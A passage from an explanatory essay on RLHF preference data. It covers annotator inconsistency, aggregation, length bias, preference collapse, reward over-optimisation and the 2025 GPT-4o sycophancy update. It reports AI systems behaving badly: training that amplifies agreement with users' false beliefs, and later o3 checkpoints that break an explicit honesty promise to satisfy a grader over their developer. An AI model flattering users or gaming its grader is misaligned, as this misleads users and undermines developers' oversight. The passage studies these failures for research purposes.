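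When the training does carry over, the content of the document matters a great deal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values if they had started with different specifications. A developer can therefore change the finished model's values by changing the specification, without changing any of the later training examples.

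### From outputs to principles

Halpern and colleagues argue that constitutions inherit the aggregation problem "one level up". A constitution combines people's views about principles, and someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. This seems right, but moving the problem has advantages. People can read and argue about a few dozen principles, which they can't do with a million labels, and a principle can include its reasons and exceptions. The organisers of a public process can also choose a voting rule deliberately, as they did in 2023, instead of accepting the one implied by a loss function.

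But people can agree on principles and still disagree about what they imply. Suppose everyone accepts that feedback on a novel should be both honest and kind, and three equal groups read the same feedback. One group thinks it is honest and kind, another thinks it is honest but unkind, and the third thinks it is kind but dishonest. Two thirds of the readers say it is honest and two thirds say it is kind, so it passes on both principles. But two thirds would reject it, because they think it fails one of the two. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on whether an output meets each principle and voting on the output itself can give opposite results, even when everyone is consistent and applies the same constitution.

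Developers who use constitutions therefore still have to aggregate people's judgments, but they do so at a different stage, which can change whose view prevails. A developer could measure how often this happens by asking the same people to judge each principle separately and the answer as a whole. OpenAI's consultation collected part of the data this test would need, since participants ranked whole answers and explained their rankings in writing. The developer would still have to decide beforehand which verdict counts when the two conflict.

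## Do annotators' choices express stable preferences?

A reward model's score can measure a shared standard, give the result of a vote or average different tastes only if the labels reflect what annotators think. If many annotators have no settled preference, the labels contain little to measure, count or keep separate. Political scientists and psychologists encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

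### Older evidence from surveys and gambles

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans had given to the same political questions between 1956 and 1960. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated. On the role of private business in housing and electric power, a minority seemed to hold a firm view and everyone else seemed to have answered at random. Converse used the term *non-attitudes* for answers from people who have no opinion on a question but answer it anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same weak correlations even if people's views were stable.

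Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in 1971. They offered people one gamble with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If choices and prices reflected the same underlying preference, they should have agreed.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can change which option most people choose. They described a disease expected to kill 600 people, and 72% of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and 22% chose it.

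Slovic later argued that people often form a preference when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, a person with such a *constructed preference* cares about the matter, but the question affects which of their concerns they give the most weight. Their label can therefore provide some information about what they value, even if they would choose differently next week.

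### Accidental repeats in two datasets

Choosing between two chatbot responses is a more concrete task than deciding who should run the power stations, so these findings might not carry over. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by finding cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests were. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and scored the similarity of the lists, with 1 meaning identical. The researchers kept pairs that scored above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

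By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include cases where annotators may not have contradicted themselves. The prompts and the model's responses were both identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases, and people may reasonably rate different responses differently. The 673 PluriHarms cases came from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that the two requests differed in harmfulness in four of those pairs. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator had rated the worse request as clearly worse, as the researchers thought a sensible annotator should.

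The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. Pairing four models' answers to each of PRISM's 8,011 opening messages would give about 48,000 pairs, so the pool probably consists mostly of different models' answers to the same message. If so, the 56% mainly shows that people liked some answers more than others.

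The best evidence in PluriHarms comes from the three pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Other people might see a real difference between the requests in some pairs.

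Rewording the instructions seems to disrupt annotators' judgments less than rewording the thing being judged. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten annotators rate examples under differently worded instructions. Their agreement was about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the rewording had lowered it by only about 0.07.

### Why people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person gave different ratings to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four classes.

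| Class | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | The model repeats the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

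The researchers called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no preference that the person might have been expressing. They called it a constructed preference if there were good grounds for both ratings, as when a neutral answer could seem either balanced or evasive. All 18 greetings and similar pleasantries counted as non-attitudes. Their rule made this result almost inevitable, though they took it as a sign that their classes were meaningful.

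The striking ratings of the greeting have other possible explanations. The person may have moved the slider carelessly, or PRISM may have shown the greeting beside better responses on one occasion and worse ones on another. The classification can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers admit that they were interpreting ratings rather than observing anyone's thoughts. They picked the 44 cases because the ratings differed, so the sample can't show how often people give an identical response the same rating.

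### Did inconsistency change the verdicts?

The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. This suggests that inconsistency makes the pooled verdict more permissive, rather than just adding noise that cancels out.

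But "inconsistent" here describes an annotator's ratings of different requests, since nobody rated the same one twice. For each annotator, the researchers took all the requests on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided the variation in their ratings by the variation among random sets of the same person's ratings. Suppose one annotator rates five self-harm requests at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in order of severity, and another gives all five 90. The first may well come out as less consistent, despite having judged the requests more carefully. Filtering this way tends to keep people who condemn a whole theme, which could explain the 13-point difference even if everyone's preferences are stable.

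The 18.6% figure may be the sum of two separate results. In simulations described in an appendix, five annotators at a time voted on each of the 150 requests. Using only the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. Li and colleagues, who built PluriHarms, also aimed for 84% of the requests to fall in the middle of their range of severity, where a small shift in ratings can reverse a majority. Ordinary training data should contain more clear cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

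### Repeats on purpose

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests stability more directly in a small experiment. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They were judging for themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a developer wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

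They preferred the same answer again in 68% of the 75 repeats. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Someone choosing at random would repeat their choice at most 50% of the time, and someone who picks their usual favourite four times in five would repeat it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the failures were probably not reversals. With so few repeats, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that people have real preferences between such answers but don't hold them very firmly.

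Something like Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals also appears in preference data. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. For 500 pairs judged by people, the ratings and choices agreed only 41% of the time. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they gave opposite winners. The data pools different annotators, so some of this disagreement is between people rather than within one person.

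Whether people compared or rated responses also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues used a language model's labels to train one reward model on ratings and another on choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results in pairs, picking with the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the ratings-trained model. When people rated responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained model.

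### Secretly swapped choices

In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried this with preference labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After four of the comparisons, the website showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. The workers pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%).

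This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants could see both responses when they chose, but after the swap they could see only one and had to remember the other. Someone can choose a response for a good reason and soon forget its wording, or notice the swap and not mention it. In 34.5% of the justifications, participants described the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. The 91% figure isn't an error rate for labels either, because ordinary annotation records the first choice and doesn't swap it. To test the original choices, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again.

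The experiment casts more doubt on the reasons people give for their choices. In 21% of cases, participants justified their choice with features of the text they had rejected. One participant rejected a muddled answer about Lucifer and the morning star, then praised it as specific and accurate. OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec collected written reasons along with rankings. Developers who want to learn why people prefer something should be careful with such explanations.

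Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, while the rest went along with it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models could reread their earlier reasoning, which made the test easier. When they had given only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 went along in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%, though six models still almost always objected. Most models also gave up a correctly reported choice when told that the other response was better. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date.

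### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In another experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models of two sizes on the result, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss that the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was shrinking. The gap halved once 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

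A developer could roughly correct for the shrinking gap, because random errors pull scores together without changing their order, as in the earlier example of careless annotators. The policy responds to the score multiplied by the tilt strength, so doubling the tilt strength would make up for uniformly halved scores. The correction isn't exact, because errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

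Errors concentrated on close comparisons did more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, changed only slightly more than the first test, at 44%.

Annotators are also probably least stable on close comparisons, but indecision alone wouldn't produce the errors in Wu's experiment. An annotator with no preference gets a close comparison wrong only half the time, while every close comparison there was labeled wrong. Errors that consistent would require a systematic bias toward the worse response when two are close in quality. The experiment also contains no estimate of how many real labels are wrong.

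### Length and style

A preference for longer answers is the most familiar candidate for such a bias. It can be reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. It becomes a bias when annotators can't easily judge the content and treat length, neat formatting or technical vocabulary as a sign of quality.

Suppose 100 people compare a long response with a short one. Sixty have no real preference but must choose, and 70% of them pick the long one because it looks more thorough. The other 40 have a preference, and 65% of them prefer the short one. The long response gets 42 votes from the first group and 14 from the second, so it wins 56 to 44, even though most people with a preference favored the short one. Asking more people would not correct this.

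The evidence on how much annotators favour longer text is mixed. Correcting for length reduced the measured advantage of OpenAI's 2020 summaries but didn't remove it. Bansal and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses didn't differ noticeably in length, but they had limited all responses to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for padding.

Reward models can also favour length more than their labels justify. Even when Wu reversed half the labels, the smaller model tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj and colleagues edited responses to be longer, vaguer, more list-like or fuller of jargon, and found that reward models favoured the edited versions more than people did. Lambert warns in the lecture on preference data that subtle biases pass directly from the data into the model.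 A developer who finds a bias in a reward model should therefore check the labels, but can't assume that the annotators caused it.

### Outcomes or decisions

Even a perfectly stable annotator may use a different criterion from the one built into the reward model. When people compare clips of a robot or a game, researchers usually assume that they prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

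They imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car is already heading for a crash and escapes with a scrape. If a scrape scores −1 and a crash scores −50, the first clip totals 0 and the second totals −1, so the usual model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. Most people would surely prefer the second, because its driver did as well as possible while the other driver caused a crash.

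Knox and colleagues measure this with *regret*, the total value that a clip's actions throw away compared with the best available actions:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the value of situation s, as in Bellman's equation, and Q*(s, a) is the highest total reward one can expect after taking action a in s. If the crash has become unavoidable by the end of the first clip, that clip's regret is 50 and the second clip's is 0. The chance that a person prefers a clip is a logistic function of how much lower its regret is than the other clip's. In a simple driving game, this model predicted people's choices better than the usual one, and the rewards fitted with it led to better policies.

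*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people judge decisions, the fitted score measures how good an action is compared with the best available action, not how much reward it brings. A developer who uses the wrong model of how people choose will misread that score.

This matters less for most chatbot training, where annotators judge one complete response and the two models largely coincide. The models can differ when people judge part of a longer task. For example, half an hour of work by a coding agent might consist of sound decisions that haven't produced results yet, or a shortcut that happens to pass the tests.

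Training can also change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) trained participants to judge by either reward or regret, and their choices then closely followed the one they had learned. The training didn't always carry over to a new task, perhaps because it tired participants. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in only some settings. The researchers conclude that labels are better understood as answers to a survey than as observations of stable preferences.

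### Inattention, averaging and clear cases

One objection is that the annotators were inattentive, so developers should pay them better and remove the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies depended on the content. Neither point rules out inattention. Attention checks catch people who never read but can miss those whose minds wander by the fortieth greeting, and people may well concentrate less on dull content. Inattention is probably the best explanation for a high rating of a response that merely repeats the question. It is a weaker explanation for the memory experiment, in which people were comparing answers to their own questions.

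Inconsistencies in individual annotators' choices often cancel out in a large dataset. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports a study of where people would accept advertisements in chatbot answers. When the researchers randomly split the labels into halves, both halves gave nearly the same average preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This shows only that the average is stable. Individual annotators could have firm preferences, feel torn or choose at random, and a bias they all share would appear in both halves.

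PluriHarms contains examples of both outcomes. In an equivalent pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were 48 and 49. In the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. Individual reactions to the wording cancelled out in the first pair but not in the second, where more annotators wouldn't have removed the gap.

The most convincing reply is that most comparisons have a clear winner, and that people mainly hesitate over whether there is any difference. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained staff and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of them and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most disagreements one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were also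 between a tie and a choice, although the researchers had already excluded the annotator who disagreed most with the others.

This reply works best when annotators can call a tie. If they have to choose, they record a preference even when they are unsure, and any small bias can decide which one. A developer can also keep only strong preferences, as the memory study did, but that left it with 291 of its 673 clear choices. Clear cases will probably also become rarer as models improve, because two responses from a strong model are more often both good.

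### What repeated labels would settle

Asking people the same question again can tell torn annotators from firmly divided ones, as with the goldfish poems. It can also measure how much of their disagreement is settled when the truth lies somewhere in between. Suppose each annotator has a personal probability p of picking poem A whenever they see the pair. If annotators' repeated choices are independent, then

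repeat agreement − agreement between different people = 2 × variance of p

For a 70 to 30 split, the difference is zero if everyone is equally torn and 42 percentage points if everyone is settled.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they would also have repeated their own choices only 73% of the time, their disagreements came from instability, and there were no settled differences for a pluralist to preserve. Most of the disagreement would reflect stable differences between them if they would have repeated 95% of their choices. The memory experiment can't show which is true because its participants judged answers to their own questions, so nobody else judged the same pairs.

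Such a study wouldn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Those 500 repeats would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 11 in the memory experiment. The developer should hide earlier answers, swap the positions of the two responses and wait long enough for people to forget what they chose, but not so long that real changes of mind get counted as instability.

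Repeated comparisons can't reveal a stable distortion. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Someone who always picks the longer response would also get a perfect score for consistency. To detect this length bias, a developer would need pairs with the same content but different lengths.

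## How optimisation enlarges a bias in the labels

Training can enlarge a slight but stable bias, such as a preference for longer answers, that would otherwise do little harm. It weights responses exponentially by their scores rather than matching the proportions of annotators' choices. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small gap between two scores can therefore shift a lot of probability when the tilt strength, β, is large.

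### From 70% to 98.6%

In the goldfish example, 70 of 100 annotators chose poem A, and the base policy wrote each poem half the time. With a tilt strength β of 1, the trained policy reproduced the annotators' split. In general, its odds of writing A are (70/30)^β. At β = 5 they are about 69 to 1, so the policy writes A 98.6% of the time.

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues called this *preference collapse* in 2024. It can happen even when the labels and the reward model contain no mistakes. It also leaves some readers better off. If the annotators are firmly divided and readers share their tastes, a randomly chosen reader gets the poem they prefer 69% of the time at β = 5, up from 58% at β = 1. But the 30% who prefer B get it only 1.4% of the time, down from 30%.

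Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes the ideal policy match the annotators' split regardless of the base policy. But staying close to the base policy also keeps the model writing normal text, so they needed a modified version for language models.

At InstructGPT's tilt strength of 50, the ideal policy would give B a probability of practically zero. Real training only approximates that policy, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its exact size.

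### When training makes a behaviour more common

The same arithmetic applies when the majority is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact condition for a behaviour to become more common and applies it to sycophancy, in particular to agreement with a user's false belief.

Let g(y) be 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of g is the behaviour's rate. The ideal trained policy gives y the probability π_base(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's responses. With all averages taken over those same responses, the two rates are

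new rate = E[g exp(βr)] / Z

old rate = E[g] = E[g] E[exp(βr)] / Z

The last step only multiplies and divides by Z. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

new rate − old rate = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Because Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(βr) is positive, meaning that base-policy responses that show the behaviour have a higher exp(βr) on average than those that don't. The derivation assumes nothing about people, so it holds for any reward, including one that a program computes.

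Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it 30% of the time. Annotators prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, so an agreeing response scores 0.2 higher than a correction. For simplicity, all agreeing responses have the same score, and so do all corrections.

| Tilt strength | Poem A, chosen in 70% of labels | Agreement with the false belief, chosen in 55% of labels |
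|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 70% | 34% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 96% |

A bias that moves only five labels in a hundred away from an even split can turn an occasional fault into the usual response. Optimisation would also amplify a bias against sycophancy. If annotators had chosen the correction 55% of the time, agreement would have fallen from 30% to 5% at β = 10.

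The effect also depends on the starting rate. If the base policy agreed only 1% of the time, the same labels would raise the rate to 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

Developers who check only average scores can wrongly predict whether training will increase or reduce agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections score far higher on average, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At β = 3 it rises to 64%, because the exponential gives the few charming responses much more weight. A developer who first tested weak training, at β = 1, would have concluded that stronger training was safe.

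Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N responses and returning the one with the highest score. In the 55% example, this method, called *best-of-N*, returns an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N responses agrees. With N = 4, the chance of this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same as after training at β = 10. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the chance would still be 76% if annotators had chosen agreement 50.1% of the time.

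### How the bias gets into the score

For human labels, Shapira and colleagues use the comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction. They convert the rate at which annotators choose the agreeing response in each pair into log-odds, then average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices correctly, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing responses minus that of the corrections. If the model is only approximately correct, a positive average still guarantees that agreeing responses have the higher mean score, provided the average is large enough relative to the model's errors.

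The gap can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1% of the time. Annotators choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09. This negative average keeps agreement from rising only if training is extremely weak. At β = 1, the policy has almost stopped writing the obsequious responses, and agreement has risen from 30% to 37%.

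Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. An agreeing response can feel kinder, even to an annotator who knows it is wrong, and an annotator may share the user's misconception. Because of the second reason, they conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they haven't tested this. The conjecture would apply to Anthropic's 2022 annotators, who judged replies in their own conversations, and to users' ratings such as those used in the GPT-4o update.

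Balancing the topics in the dataset wouldn't remove this bias. If annotators reward agreement with a user who thinks climate change is a hoax and with one who overstates its effects, the reward model will learn to favour agreement with both.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

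They then used these gaps to predict how best-of-N would change a different model's responses. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where corrections had scored higher. In a separate comparison, the same model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The prediction about direction held up well, but the 30% to 40% figure is less secure. The researchers produced the agreeing and correcting responses by giving the generating model different instructions, so the two groups may also differ in warmth, confidence or length, which the researchers didn't adjust for. Some prompts are also odd tests of accuracy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are small by current standards, and on most prompts they favoured the correction.

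### Subtracting the bias

If a developer can't remove the bias from the labels, they can subtract it from the score. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty, λ, for agreeing with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the 55% example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the gap in scores. The trained policy then agrees 30% of the time, the same as before training. It is the closest of all the policies that don't increase agreement, measured by KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

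The penalty keeps the bias from growing but leaves the original 30% in place. It also requires software that recognises agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. A developer who could reliably identify those prompts could reward accuracy directly. Training against an imperfect detector risks teaching the policy to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts.

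Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduces sycophancy under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their more exact version of this penalty, and nobody has yet shown that it preserves more of the benefits of training.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can also be wrong where the labels were right, especially on texts unlike any that annotators compared. *Over-optimisation* means training a policy so heavily against a reward model that its score rises while real quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in 2020 using human judges. Moderate training improved the policy's summaries, but heavier training made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement.

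Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much for so many experiments, so a large reward model stood in for the annotators. Its scores counted as true quality, and its choices supplied the labels for smaller reward models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in true quality roughly followed

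best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. Larger reward models and more labels allowed more improvement before the decline. A KL penalty didn't raise the true quality reached at a given distance from the base policy, so it worked much like stopping early. Because a model supplied the labels, these results concern any imperfect copy of a standard. They don't measure how far human labels are from what people really want.

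In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO shows the same decline even though it has no separate reward model, sometimes before a single pass through the data. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that training several reward models and using the more pessimistic scores largely prevented over-optimisation in a set-up like Gao's. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that such ensembles help but don't solve the problem, because reward models trained on the same data share some errors. Shared errors limit majority votes among annotators in the same way.

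In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested human judges, who had a few minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the model got no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Collecting more labels from the same people under the same time limit wouldn't have fixed this.

Developers can't rely on the reward model's score to detect this problem, because a rising score shows only that the optimisation is working. Wu used reward models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, yet their scores from the corrupted model rose steadily as the number of responses to choose from increased. The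 scores had to rise because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of four, even if the numbers are meaningless.

### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn a more general strategy than flattery or padding, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that uses this strategy behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims.

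In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI tried to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If both copies follow the grader, they should write code differently, and the size of the difference measures how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour.

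The test had to set the grader's preferences against someone else's because simpler tests are ambiguous. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend varied between tests. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

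| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the later version was mostly following the grader's preference over its developer's. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. The earlier version broke it much less often after reading either set, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

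These results don't show that training on human preferences makes models seek approval. The training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and the documents described an automated grader of code. The versions tested also differed from the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, and suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation. Testing that would require documents about what human annotators reward, and a set of conversations to check for the effect.

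The effect may not be general even for automated graders. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. One attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

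The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers used an approach from population genetics to predict changes in a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. They based their predictions on how common a behaviour was at the start and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. This closely resembles Shapira and colleagues' result, in which a behaviour's growth depends on the same two quantities.

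Varied training gives an extra advantage to a general strategy, such as guessing what the grader wants. Suppose this strategy starts out a thousand times less likely than a habit suited to the task, and each of 1,000 updates adds 0.01 to the log-odds of whatever strategy succeeded. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies gain 10 in log-odds and the ratio between them stays the same. If the updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each needing its own habit, each habit gains only 1, while guessing what the grader wants still gains 10 and ends up about eight times as likely as any one habit.

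*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue for this effect, and finds that enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction applies to any reward. It is awkward for developers because they usually add variety to make good behaviour carry over to new situations.

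Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper that trained simulated robots on human comparisons, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, he argued that machine learning optimises for what people can measure, which may diverge from what they want, and that training could also produce systems that seek influence for themselves. The o3 results give some support to the first worry, but breaking a promise in a coding test is very different from seizing power, and none of these experiments shows how likely a model is to seize power.

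## What has happened in deployed assistants

When a deployed assistant misbehaves, it is hard to tell how much preference training contributed. Many things change at once, as the developer updates the data, instructions and features and users learn what to ask for. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one part of a model's training and leaving the rest alone.

Some harms come from averaging the preferences of people who want different things. If 60% of annotators favour one political slant and 40% favour another, a developer could get a different assistant by hiring different annotators, changing the voting rule or training a model for each group. Other harms come from preferences that nearly everyone shares. If almost every novelist rates praise of their own book above criticism of it, then voting rules such as Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries will all select the praise,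 and a reward model trained separately for each novelist will favour praise too. Flattery seems to be a harm of this second kind, and the best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored it over the weekend and changed its standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

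OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

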